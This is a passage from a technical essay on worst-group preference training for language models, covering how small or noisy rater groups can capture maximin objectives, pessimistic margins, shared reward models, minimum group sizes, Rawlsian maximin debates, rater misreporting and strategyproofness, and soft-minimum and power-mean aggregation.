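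Whether preference training needs this correction depends on where the developer measures the loss. On the training data, memorisation probably makes D's loss too low, and the adjustment would offset some of that error. Loss measured on fresh comparisons doesn't have this error, so the adjustment only gives D extra weight for being small. At $C=2$ it adds 0.40 to D's loss and 0.04 to each large group's. The difference of 0.36 is just over half of 0.69, every group's starting loss under direct preference optimisation.

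Nothing suggests that 2 is the right constant for language models. Sagawa and colleagues chose it by accuracy on held-out images from the worst group, and a developer with 25 comparisons can hold out very few. They also built the small group themselves, by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, so its labels were presumably reliable. The result is good evidence that the adjustment helps small groups with reliable labels, but weak evidence that it would help D, whose 25 labels may come from one careless rater.

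### Pessimism with several parties

Pessimistic estimates are also an established method in offline preference learning, where the developer has a fixed set of comparisons and can't collect more. There the margin, much like the divergence penalty, discourages responses unlike those the raters saw, because reward estimates for those responses are unreliable.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, extended this approach to several parties, each of which may be a person or a rater group. Their method estimates a reward for every party and builds a set of rewards compatible with that party's comparisons. It then scores each candidate policy by the least favourable reward in the set. In the egalitarian version, the developer picks the policy whose lowest score across the parties is highest. Leaving aside a cap on the size of the reward parameters, party $m$'s score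 works out as

$$\hat V_m(\pi) \;-\; \Gamma\,\big\lVert \Sigma_m^{-1/2}\,\bar\phi(\pi) \big\rVert$$

where $\hat V_m(\pi)$ is the party's estimated average reward, $\bar\phi(\pi)$ is the average embedding of the policy's responses, and $\Sigma_m$ records which kinds of difference between responses the party's comparisons covered. The margin is large when the policy gives responses about which the party's data are uninformative.

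This guarantees, with high probability, that the policy's true minimum (the value for the party that is truly worst off) is at least as high as its pessimistic score. The true minimum therefore falls short of the best possible minimum by no more than the pessimistic score understates the best policy's minimum.

The radius $\Gamma$ is the same for every party. Zhong and colleagues note that when parties differ in size, their results still hold if $n$, the number of comparisons per party, is set to the smallest party's count. D's 25 comparisons therefore make the radius about ten times as wide for all four parties as it would be if each had 2,500. The scores then differ through coverage. D's 25 comparisons probably cover few kinds of response, so D is still likely to have the largest margin.

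This margin depends on the policy, unlike the fixed margin in the win-rate example. Training can shrink D's margin by moving the policy towards responses like the ones D's raters happened to compare, which would raise D's pessimistic score even if D's raters were no happier with the new responses. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it requires many more comparisons per party than the embedding has dimensions, and language-model embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

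In a second algorithm from the same paper, missing data from one party can affect everyone even though the algorithm takes no minimum over parties. It averages across parties how often each response beats each other one, then subtracts a margin set by the party with the fewest comparisons of that pair. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and A, B and C unanimously prefer the first while D has never compared them. With the failure probability set at 5%, the margin is about 3.8, on a scale that runs only from −1 to 1. Under the formula, the resulting policy gives the preferred response only 60% of the time, whereas it would always give that response if D were excluded.

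### Sharing data between groups

Deciding whether D is the worst-off group is only part of the difficulty. When D is selected, training follows D's reward model, and 25 comparisons are very little to fit one on. *SharedRep-RLHF* addresses this by letting groups share part of the reward model. It writes group $u$'s reward as

$$r_u(x,y) = \big\langle \phi(x,y),\; B\,w_u \big\rangle$$

The matrix $B$ turns the embedding $\phi$ into $K$ shared traits, such as brevity or a positive tone, and is fitted to comparisons from all groups. The weights $w_u$ measure how much each trait matters to group $u$. They are non-negative and sum to one, so with two traits only one number has to be estimated from D's comparisons.

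For separate reward models, the paper cites an error bound that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N_u}$, where $N_u$ is the group's number of comparisons. For the shared model, it states a bound that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the total number of comparisons. In the four-group pool, $N$ is 7,525, so D's bound would be about 17 times tighter with the shared model, ignoring constant factors.

That is too optimistic for a very small group. The other groups' data can show which traits matter to people in general, but not which of them matter to D. If D had supplied a single comparison, its weights would remain largely a guess however much data everyone else provided. The corresponding bound from Zhong and colleagues, who also assume shared traits, keeps the two parts separate:

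$$\Gamma \;\propto\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}$$

Here $r$ is the number of shared traits, $d$ the dimension of the embedding, $M$ the number of parties and $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure. The middle term comes from learning the traits, and it falls as more parties contribute. The first term comes from learning one party's own weights, and adding parties does not reduce it.

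Pooling can still help a great deal, because the trait-learning term is often much larger than the other. Zhong and colleagues ran a simulation with 24 parties, 24 dimensions and 3 shared traits, in which half the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the rest. The shared model led to better policies than separate models at every sample size they tried, from 150 to 3,000 comparisons for the smaller parties. It also did better than a single reward model fitted to everybody, including when the policies were judged by how the worst-off party fared. Since no party was tiny compared with the others, the simulation doesn't test a case like D's.

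The fitted traits may also leave out something that only a small minority cares about. D supplies a third of one per cent of the data used to fit the traits, and if they omit something D cares about, no choice of weights will represent D's preferences. In *SharedRep-RLHF*'s experiments, pooling gave the most consistent gains when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less, but the minority there shared a trait with the majority.

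*SharedRep-RLHF* also uses a pessimistic margin, and here the margin doesn't affect which group comes out lowest. It depends on the total amount of data and on the policy, but not on the group. Subtracting the same amount from every group's reward leaves their order unchanged:

$$\min_u \big\{ \hat R_u(\pi) - c(\pi) \big\} \;=\; \min_u \hat R_u(\pi) \;-\; c(\pi)$$

The margin still discourages responses that the pooled data cover poorly, which was the original purpose of pessimism. If a developer instead gave each group a margin based on its own data, D's margin would be about ten times as wide as a large group's, and D would usually set the minimum.

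### How much data it takes to find the worst-off group

*SharedRep-RLHF* also has a theorem on how many comparisons are enough for its method to come within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-group value. The number is the larger of two quantities. One grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and is the usual cost of learning a good policy. The other is the cost of making sure that the group with the lowest estimated reward is also the one with the lowest true reward. Apart from factors for the reward model and the coverage of the data, it is

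$$\left(\frac{\ln|\mathcal{Y}| + 2}{\Delta}\right)^{4}$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible responses and $\Delta$ is the entropy gap between the worst-off group's induced distribution and the nearest other group's. This expression applies when $\Delta$ is close to the largest value it could take. For smaller gaps the formula is more complicated, but it also grows as $1/\Delta^4$, up to logarithmic factors.

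This theorem is a poor guide for planning data collection. For responses of 100 tokens (word pieces) and a vocabulary of 50,000, $\ln|\mathcal{Y}|$ is about 1,080. With an entropy gap of 1, the expression exceeds a trillion even before the remaining factors are included. That many comparisons would be sufficient under the theorem, but may not be necessary. The theorem also relies on the entropy lemma, which fails for some rewards.

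The fourth power may come from going through entropy rather than from the task itself. Telling two win rates apart takes far fewer comparisons. For two groups with $n$ comparisons each, a gap of $\lambda$ exceeds the 95% margin once $n$ reaches about $1.9/\lambda^2$, which is 770 comparisons per group for a gap of five points. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán, 2024) proves a bound for supervised learning in which the number of samples needed to tell the groups apart is also proportional to $1/\lambda^2$, multiplied by the number of groups and the number of model parameters. The number of parameters matters because the groups must be ranked correctly for every model that training might pass through.

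Their algorithm handles uncertainty without favoring large or small groups. It first draws a sample of the same size from each group. At each step, it ranks the groups by their loss on these samples and looks for a clear gap in the ranking. Only groups above the gap can receive training weight at that step. If there is no clear gap, all groups can.

The method assumes that the developer can request another example from any group at any time, which a fixed pool doesn't allow. With 25 comparisons from D, D's win rate would have to differ from A's by about 20 points to exceed the 95% margin.

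### Minimum group sizes

A simpler remedy is to leave a group out of the minimum until it has enough data. To set the threshold, the developer decides how precisely to measure each group's win rate. The 95% margin is at most $1.96 \times 0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so a margin of 0.05 requires

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 384$$

A margin of ten points would take 96 comparisons, and a margin of two points about 2,400. D falls short of all three thresholds.

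A threshold of 384 comparisons limits the size of chance errors more than their frequency. If D had 384 comparisons and the model served it as well as the other groups, D would still have the lowest estimate about 38% of the time. But that estimate would typically be off by 2.6 points instead of 10, so far less training would go to D by mistake.

The calculation also covers only one group at a time. With twenty groups of 384 comparisons each, an average of one group's estimate will be off by more than five points, and if that estimate is too low, the minimum will tend to select that group. Keeping all twenty estimates within five points at once, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 910 comparisons per group.

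The number of raters matters as well, because answers from the same person are not independent. Suppose ten people supply the 384 comparisons, and the correlation between two answers from the same person is 0.1. By the standard correction from survey sampling, those comparisons give only as much information as about 81 independent ones, and the margin of error is 11 points instead of 5. If a single careless person supplied all 384, the developer would have a precise estimate of only that person's answers. A sensible rule would therefore set a minimum number of raters as well as comparisons.

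A minimum count of comparisons controls how precisely the developer can measure a group, while a minimum share of the population sets how large a group must be before its interests can direct the training. In a pool of a million comparisons, a group with 1% of the data has 10,000 comparisons, which is plenty to measure it but below a 5% minimum share. In a pool of 1,000, a group with 20% of the data meets that minimum but has only 200 comparisons.

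Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, used a minimum share to protect groups that the developer can't identify. Their method considers every way of reweighting the training data within a set distance of the original and trains for the worst one. A hidden group with share $\alpha$ is itself one such reweighting, with weight $1/\alpha$ on its own examples and zero on all others. It lies within a chi-square distance (a measure of how far the weights depart from equality) of

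$$\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\right)^2$$

So if the developer allows reweightings up to that distance, the worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss of any group with share $\alpha$ or more. Keeping the worst-case loss low therefore protects every such group, and it doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group.

This approach weakens quickly as the minimum share falls. The allowed distance is 16 for groups of 20%, about 9,800 for groups of 1%, and 90,000 for D's share of the pool. At 90,000, nearly all the weight can fall on a handful of comparisons.

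*Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) describes a tighter version of the same guarantee, in which the average loss on the worst share $\alpha$ of examples is at least as high as the average loss of any group of that size. For D, that share is the worst 25 of the 7,525 comparisons. A flip rate of just 1% in group A would produce about 25 reversed labels, enough to fill that set once the model had learned A's real preferences. A developer who set the minimum share low enough to protect D would then train largely on A's reversed labels.

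### The minorities that a size rule leaves out

The main objection to minimum group sizes is that they exclude the people the worst-group objective is meant to protect. Minorities tend to supply little data because there are fewer of them and developers often recruit them badly. A strict threshold of 384 comparisons would exclude a group with 383 from setting the minimum, even though it has only one comparison fewer than a group that qualifies.

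The exclusion may also reinforce itself. Hashimoto and colleagues study a setting in which users are more likely to leave a service that works badly for them, and the developer retrains on data from those who stay. In one simulation of ordinary average-loss training, two groups start with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Chance fluctuations then make one group slightly smaller, the model begins to favour the other, and after 500 rounds the smaller group has almost disappeared from the data. A group below a size threshold has no more protection than the shrinking group in this simulation, so if its members stop rating because the model serves them badly, it will never reach the threshold.

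A developer could merge small groups instead of dropping them, but the result depends on which groups are merged. If D joins group C, it supplies only 1% of the merged group's comparisons, so its preferences barely affect the average. Merging several small groups with similar preferences would work better. If their preferences differ, the disagreement may raise the merged group's noise floor enough to draw the training weight to it.

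Pooling avoids some of this, because each group keeps its own estimate while borrowing information from the rest. A more radical approach uses no predefined groups. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. They fit a small set of reward functions so that, for any two responses, the weighted share of functions preferring the first matches the share of raters who prefer it. They then train a separate policy on each function.

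A tiny group can't capture a system of this kind because its influence is proportional to its size, but the system also gives it little protection. If the fit is otherwise perfect, leaving out a group that makes up a share $s$ of the raters raises the average squared error by at most $s^2$. For a group with 5% of the raters, that is 0.0025, which a developer could easily overlook. The method is therefore better suited to representing a range of views than to guaranteeing a minimum for each group.

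The most direct answer is to collect more labels. D needs another 359 comparisons to reach the 384 threshold, a small expense beside the 7,500 the developer has already bought from the other groups. These should come from new raters, so that the developer can find out whether D is a real minority or one careless person. A low lower bound is a better reason to recruit more people from the group than to retrain everyone's model, because recruitment narrows the margin of error.

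Some groups will still be small, such as speakers of a language with few available raters. For these groups, the developer has to decide whether it is worse to give a well-served group too much weight or to overlook a badly served one. The table of estimates quantifies that trade-off, but choosing between the rows is a value judgement.

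## Theory: groups that cannot be satisfied and groups that misreport

More labels would remove the uncertainty about group D, but they might confirm that D is the worst-off group and that the developer can do little about it. D's raters may want something that no allowed model can supply, or something that a model can supply only by serving the other groups badly. Ranking groups by regret helps a good deal when no allowed model can satisfy D, but it doesn't resolve what to do when D can gain only at the others' expense.

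### Preferences that no model can meet

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The standard one has a reward of 0.9 for each of groups A, B and C, and 0.1 for D. D's favourite has a reward of 0.2 for D and 0.3 for each of the others. If the policy gives D's favourite with probability $p$, and one ignores the divergence penalty, the expected rewards are

$$R_D = 0.1 + 0.1p, \qquad R_{A,B,C} = 0.9 - 0.6p$$

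D has the lowest reward at every value of $p$, so the maximin policy always gives D's favourite. D gains 0.1 and each of the other groups loses 0.6. The result would be the same with fifty other groups.

The regret rule compares each group with its own best case, which is 0.2 for D and 0.9 for the others. D's regret is $0.1(1-p)$ and the others' is $0.6p$. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at $p = 1/7$, where every group has a regret of about 0.086. The table also includes two other rules.

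| Rule | Chance of D's favourite | D's reward | Each other group's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Smallest worst regret | 1/7 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Highest worst gain over an even reference policy | 1/2 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Highest worst reward | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The gain rule returns the reference policy because any move away from an even split leaves someone worse off than before.

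Comparisons would show only that D prefers its favourite by 0.1 and that the others prefer the standard response by 0.6, so the developer would have to choose a zero point for each group's rewards. If that choice added 0.6 to both of D's rewards, the maximin policy would give D's favourite only two times in seven, and if it added 0.8, the policy would never give it. The regret rule gives it one time in seven wherever the zero point is set. A preference that cannot be met therefore captures maximin training only if the developer's scale puts the group at the bottom, either by convention or because raters also gave absolute scores.

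A developer who monitors group weights could misread the regret rule's solution. D holds six sevenths of the weight in that solution, although the policy gives D's favourite only one time in seven. D's preference is so weak that only a large weight can balance it against the others' strong preference.

Regret can also make a badly served group appear well served. If the model barely writes D's language, even a model trained for D alone will do badly, so D's regret will be low. The right response may be to collect text in that language and improve the base model, which would raise the best reward D could get. A developer who uses regret should therefore also check how well a model trained for each group alone serves that group. If it scores low, the other groups aren't the obstacle, and reweighting the training won't help much.

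### Preferences that others have to pay for

Suppose that D's favourite has a reward of 0.9 for D instead of 0.2, with everything else unchanged. Every group's highest possible reward is then 0.9, so its regret is 0.9 minus its reward. The group with the lowest reward therefore has the highest regret, and both rules choose the same policy. That policy gives D's favourite four times in seven, which leaves every group with a reward of about 0.56. Compared with always getting the standard response, D gains 0.46 and the other three groups lose 0.34 each.

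Whether this is capture depends on D's size, and perhaps on the reasons for D's preferences, but neither rule takes these into account. The compromise may seem fair if D is a quarter of the population, and absurd if D is one person in ten thousand. If D's favourite response insults the members of group C, the regret rule still counts D's disappointment at not getting it like any other regret. The rule measures that disappointment against a policy designed for D alone, which is a convenient benchmark, but D has no obvious claim to a policy that ignores everyone else's interests.

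The regret rule depends on how much each group stands to lose. If each of the others lost 6 instead of 0.6 from D's favourite response, the rule would give that response about 12% of the time. It therefore limits how much one group can harm another for a small benefit. The developer still has to decide how many people's moderate losses should outweigh one group's larger loss, and which preferences deserve to count.

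### The same objection in moral philosophy

Economists made these points about maximin in the 1970s, in response to the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which defended the difference principle. This principle permits inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, objected that under such a rule any benefit to the worst-off person, however small, outweighs any loss to someone better off, provided the loser doesn't end up below the worst-off person's level. The rule would seem to require medical procedures that barely keep people alive, even if paying for them reduced everyone else to poverty. Philosophers often call this the "bottomless pit" problem. Arrow also described a person in the same position as group D in the first example. This person can't get much pleasure from anything,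 and so may well be the worst off and determine how society distributes income, while getting little satisfaction from the extra money.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, gave further cases. In one, society can spend its surplus either on teaching higher mathematics to an exceptionally gifted person or on training someone with a severe intellectual disability, who would gain very little from it. The difference principle requires the training. In another, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months of life. Harsanyi argued that the principle gives the drug to the cancer patient because that patient is worse off.

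The training case is the better analogy for an unmeetable preference, since the disabled person remains the worst off whatever society does. The antibiotic case is less clear because, if we measure only how long each patient has left, whoever goes without the drug dies now, and the worst outcome is the same either way. Harsanyi notes that Rawls breaks such ties by looking at the next-worst-off person, which would favour the healthier patient. Harsanyi's conclusion follows only on a measure, such as the quality of a whole life, by which the cancer patient is worse off whoever gets the drug. The choice of scale can decide the result here, as it does in preference training.

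One of Rawls's replies was that the troubling cases won't arise in practice, because in a well-run society the position of the worst off improves as others do better. Arrow thought this plainly false as a general claim, since a government can cut welfare payments and taxes on high incomes at the same time. He added that if everyone's satisfaction did rise together, maximin would recommend the same policies as maximising total satisfaction.

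Another reply, in Rawls's *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), separated maximin as a standard of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and defended the former without relying on the latter. This weakens Harsanyi's argument that a person who followed maximin would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for fear of dying on the flight there. Harsanyi reports in a postscript that Rawls also answered the medical and educational cases by calling maximin "a macro not a micro principle", unsuited to how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi replied that one can restate every case at the scale of a country, for example by asking whether a health service should favour the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill. He also asked at what number of people the moral principles were supposed to change.

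Harsanyi's reply is convincing if the disagreement is only about scale, but Rawls's position also depends on what the rule compares. Rawls explained this more fully in *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (Rawls, 1982), in answer to Arrow's point about expensive tastes. Arrow had imagined one person content with water and soy flour and another desperate without vintage claret and plovers' eggs. Under Rawls's theory, the two are equally well off if they have the same income. Rawls accepted this implication and defended it. His principle compares people's shares of primary goods, not their satisfaction, and applies only to a society's main institutions. Primary goods are things citizens need whatever their aims: basic liberties, freedom of movement and occupation, positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. He argued that people can revise their tastes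 to suit the income they can expect, that those who have learned to live cheaply shouldn't have to pay for those who haven't, and that the intensity of a desire is not in itself a claim on others.

This is a good defence of Rawls, but it gives little support to worst-group training as developers currently practise it. A reward model's scores are much closer to measures of satisfaction than to shares of primary goods. A developer who wanted to rely on Rawls's argument would have to measure something else, such as whether a group gets accurate and readable answers to ordinary questions. The minimum would then reflect factual errors in answers written in D's language, but not D's dislike of the usual writing style.

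Arrow's other example would still be a hard case. A haemophiliac needs about $4,000 of treatment a year to be as secure as a healthy person, so the two are not equally well off on the same income. Rawls set special health needs aside in the 1982 essay and suggested that they might require a different or broader measure. People whose first language the model writes badly are in a similar position, because they can't reasonably adjust their needs to what the model offers. A developer can use the argument about responsibility for one's tastes to justify not satisfying a demand for an unusual tone of voice, but not to justify failing to serve these speakers.

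Philosophers still debate which baseline to use. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, discusses Rawls's later defence, which starts from an equal division of income and wealth. Earlier injustices would taint gains measured instead from an existing unjust society. The gain convention in preference training is open to a similar criticism, because the reference policy may already serve some groups far better than others.

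### How a group can make itself look worse off

Arrow also saw why a rule that helps the worst off gives people a reason to lie. If a government knew how much each person could earn, it could tax that ability instead of actual income, and nobody could avoid the tax by working less. Economists would reject this scheme, he wrote, because they assume that people wouldn't tell the truth about their abilities if it raised their taxes. Worst-group training also relies on self-reports, since the developer learns how well off a group is only from its raters' choices.

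Comparisons don't determine the level of a group's rewards, so raters can't use them to claim that they are worse off by a constant amount. They can misstate which response they prefer or change the apparent scale of their preferences. They can shrink the scale by sometimes picking the response they like less, or exaggerate it by picking their preferred response more consistently than they naturally would.

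Which of these pays depends on the developer's convention. The following argument is a derivation from the Bradley-Terry model, not a published result, and it ignores the divergence penalty. Two groups, D and A, have equally strong preferences and disagree on a share $c$ of pairs. The reference policy is even, and the trained policy always gives the preferred answer on the pairs where the groups agree. D's raters multiply the apparent size of all their reward gaps by $s$. The policy then gives D's answer on contested pairs with probability

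$$p_{\text{gain}} = \frac12 + \frac{1-c}{2c}\cdot\frac{1-s}{1+s}, \qquad\qquad p_{\text{regret}} = \frac{s}{1+s}$$

where the first formula applies to maximin on gains over the reference policy, with $p$ limited to the range from 0 to 1, and the second to minimax regret. Honest raters have $s = 1$ and get their way half the time under both rules.

Under the gain rule, flattening helps D because D then seems to benefit little from training. The rule gives it more of the contested pairs, and all of them once $s$ falls to $1-2c$. If the groups disagree on 20% of pairs, D has to shrink its apparent gaps to 60% of their true size. Where the true gap is 2, D's raters would pick their preferred response 77% of the time instead of 88%, which means changing only about one label in nine. Under the regret rule, the same flattening would reduce D's share of contested pairs to 37.5%. Exaggeration helps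 under this rule, because D then seems to lose more from each contested pair decided against it. Tripling the apparent gaps raises its share to 75%.

The loss-based method of Ramesh and colleagues also rewards flattening, because inconsistent labels raise a group's loss. These labels look careless, and the developer can't easily prove they were deliberate. Asking the same question twice would not expose raters who had agreed in advance which questions to answer wrongly.

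Widespread misreporting would probably do less damage under the regret rule than under the gain rule. If every group exaggerated, the labels would still show which response each group preferred, but not how strongly. If every group flattened its answers, the labels would become nearly random. Under the gain rule, a group that wanted to stop training from changing the model could choose its labels at random.

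Misreporting is easier in small groups. In a group of several hundred raters, one dishonest person barely changes the estimates, so members would have to coordinate to shift them. In a tiny group like D, one person may supply all the labels.

### What honest reporting costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want to influence the trained policy in their own favour. It assumes that each rater's reward is a linear function of known features of the response. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a better expected result by labelling according to a false reward function, whatever the other raters do.

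They prove that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof with an example of two raters and two responses. The first response is worth 1/2 to both raters. The second is worth 3/4 to rater 1 and 3/8 to rater 2. If both are honest, maximin selects the first response. If rater 1 instead pretends to dislike a feature that only the first response has, that response appears to be worth nothing to rater 1, so maximin selects the second. Rater 1's true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and rater 2's falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

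This false report lowers the apparent level of a reward, which comparisons alone can't do. It works because the linear model has no constant term and the algorithm is assumed to know every feature weight exactly, which together fix the zero point. The example is also limited to policies that always give the same response. If the policy can randomise, maximin gives the second response four times in seven after the false report, and rater 1 still gains, getting about 0.64 instead of 0.5. The false report also works under the regret rule, where it raises the chance of the second response from 67% to 86%.

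Averaging doesn't remove the problem, because Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one strategic rater can defeat the version of Zhong and colleagues' method that maximises total reward. In their example, the rater pretends to care intensely about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone. The method then switches from a response that the other raters value to one that is nearly worthless to everybody. The strategic rater gains a tiny amount, and almost all of the achievable welfare is lost.

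A more general theorem shows that with $k$ raters, any method that rules out such behaviour (a strategyproof method) can, in the worst case, achieve no more than $1/k$ of the best possible average reward, even with unlimited data. The proof treats each response as a candidate in an election and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Under that theorem, a voting rule that can elect any of three or more candidates and never rewards dishonesty must always follow one particular voter. Such a dictatorship does badly when each rater has a different favourite but all of them like the same second choice almost as much. The dictator gets a reward of 1 and the others get nearly nothing, although the shared second choice would have given everyone almost 1. A version of the theorem for randomised rules leads to the same limit.

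The theorem concerns the average reward, but its main example also applies to the minimum. In that example, the shared second choice gives every rater a reward of almost 1, while a strategyproof method achieves an average of about $1/k$. The lowest reward can't exceed the average, so in the worst case a strategyproof version of maximin training would also achieve only about $1/k$ of the best possible minimum reward. With four raters, that is a loss of about three quarters. The loss may be much smaller in ordinary disagreements.

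Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by adding an assumption and accepting approximate honesty. Their method estimates how much each rater cares about each feature and takes the median across raters, feature by feature. A rater who is already above the median can't raise it by exaggerating. The method allows for estimation error by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. With exact estimates, honesty is always the best strategy. With $n$ comparisons per rater and $d$ features, the most a rater can gain by lying is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$ times a factor that measures how well that rater's comparisons cover the possible policies.

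The added assumption is that the policy can adjust every feature independently. That seems unrealistic for language models, since a response can't be both as short and as detailed as possible. If features constrain each other, a rater may be able to gain on one by misreporting another.

The method also lowers performance. The bound on its shortfall from the best average reward has two parts, one proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$ and the other to $k\sqrt{d/n}$. Collecting more labels reduces only the second part, so with four groups and hundreds of features, the bound is probably too loose to be useful.

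The first part relies on a lemma that the median approaches the average as the number of raters grows, but this fails when opinions are lopsided. Suppose 80% of raters slightly prefer formal answers, with a weight of 0.1, and 20% strongly dislike them, with a weight of −1. The average weight is −0.12, so informal answers would give the higher average reward, but the median is 0.1, so the method chooses formal answers however many raters there are. Because it prevents the minority from exaggerating by ignoring how strongly they feel, it is a poor substitute for worst-group training, which is meant to protect such people.

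Charging raters for their influence is another way to encourage honesty. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) have each rater assign probabilities to the candidate answers instead of picking one. They assume that a rater's satisfaction depends on how close the combined probabilities are to the rater's own, and that any cost the developer imposes subtracts directly from that satisfaction. Under these assumptions, their costs make honest reporting the best strategy, and the combined result still maximises their measure of social welfare. However, the developer has to be able to impose these costs, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider financial incentives often impractical.

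Charges also fit poorly with the maximin objective. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that payment schemes for preference learning often build on the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss that their report causes the others. In the example of the unmeetable preference, group D would have to pay 1.8, the combined loss of the other three groups, for a response that is worth only 0.1 more to it. D would do better to hide its real preference and let the others have the standard response. The charge would stop D from capturing the training but give it a reason to misreport, because the charge rewards raters for increasing the total value across groups, while the maximin rule maximizes the value for the worst-off group.

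## Theory: soft minimums, weight caps and mixtures with the average

Medians and charges are both meant to get honest labels from raters. Other remedies are meant for cases where some groups will still score low for bad reasons, and they limit how much training weight a low score can attract. They replace the minimum with something between the minimum and the average. They add little computation, since they need only the group scores that worst-group training already computes.

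### The soft minimum

Park and colleagues combine the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$ of $N$ raters or groups with the formula

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the rule is the plain average. As $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest reward, and as $\alpha$ rises towards infinity it approaches the highest. Negative values therefore give a soft minimum, which is easier to read through its temperature, $\tau = -1/\alpha$. Differentiating the formula shows how much weight each group gets:

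$$w_g = \frac{e^{-r_g/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{-r_i/\tau}}$$

Suppose group D has a reward of 0.2 and groups A, B and C have 0.6 each. The soft minimum gives D a weight of about 0.95 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.48 at 0.4. As the temperature rises further, D's weight falls toward 0.25, its weight in a simple average.

Adding the same constant to every group's reward does not change these weights. But adding 0.4 to D's reward only, at a temperature of 0.4, cuts D's weight from 0.48 to 0.25, so the developer's choice of zero point for each group still matters. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the weights as halving the temperature, so a temperature can't be interpreted until the developer has fixed the reward scale.

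Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021) study the same formula applied to losses in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, with a parameter $t$ that corresponds to $1/\tau$. The exponential update of Ramesh and colleagues is a soft minimum that hardens as training goes on. If the groups start with equal weights, the weights after $T$ steps are those of a soft minimum on the average loss so far, with a temperature of one over the step size times $T$. Stopping early therefore leaves the rule softer, even if the developer doesn't intend it. At a step size of 0.01, the temperature is 0.1 after 1,000 steps. Ramesh and colleagues used a step size of 0.5 for this update in their synthetic experiments, so the temperature reaches 0.1 after 20 steps.

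A fixed temperature reduces capture by noise. In the earlier case, a consistent group A and a group B with a 20% flip rate disagreed on 10% of pairs, and the worst-loss rule gave B's answer on those pairs 80% of the time instead of half. By the same calculation, a soft minimum gives B's answer 71% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and 55% at 0.4, while the average gives it only 40% of the time. A temperature of about 0.69 would produce an even split, but only at this flip rate, which the developer doesn't know.

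A group whose labels are all coin flips can stop training altogether under the strict minimum, but under the soft minimum training can still change the model. The group still takes weight without pushing the model in any direction. If it holds 0.48 of the weight, only 0.52 is left for the other groups' rewards, and the effect is much the same as nearly doubling the divergence penalty.

Park and colleagues apply the formula to each response and then average over responses, whereas MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's reward first. Suppose one response is worth 1 to group A and 0 to group B, a second is worth 0 to A and 1 to B, and a third is worth 0.3 to both. With a hard minimum, aggregating response by response selects the third, which gives both groups 0.3. Averaging first allows the policy to alternate between the first two, which gives each group an average of 0.5. *Navigating the Social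 Welfare Frontier* (2025) recommends aggregating across groups first when the result of a single run matters most, and averaging first when the policy runs many times and rewards accumulate. A general assistant seems closer to the second case.

### Power means and the Nash product

Economists more often use the power mean to move between the average and the minimum:

$$W_p(x) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

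At $p = 1$ this is the average, and as $p$ falls to minus infinity it approaches the minimum. As $p$ approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, known as Nash welfare. *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses the family to study several ideas of fairness with one formula, and *Projection Optimization* (2025) applies a weighted version to preference training with several groups.

A group's weight is proportional to $x_g^{\,p-1}$, so it depends on ratios of rewards, whereas the soft minimum's weights depend on differences. In the running example, D's weight is 0.25 at $p=1$, 0.5 at $p=0$, 0.75 at $p=-1$ and 0.9 at $p=-2$.

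This makes the power mean a poor defence against capture. Even if no reward can exceed 1, D's weight approaches 1 as its reward approaches zero, for any $p$ below 1. If D's reward is 0.01 and the others' rewards are 0.6, D gets 95% of the weight under the geometric mean. If $p$ is zero or negative and one group's reward is zero whatever the model does, every policy scores zero, so the scores can't be used to choose between policies. Adding 0.5 to all the rewards avoids this, but it also cuts D's weight in the running example from 0.5 to 0.34 at $p=0$.

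One version of the geometric mean behaves much better. Park and colleagues note that Zhong and colleagues also consider Nash's bargaining rule, which subtracts each group's lowest possible reward before multiplying:

$$\max_\pi \; \prod_i \big(r_i(\pi) - \min r_i\big)$$

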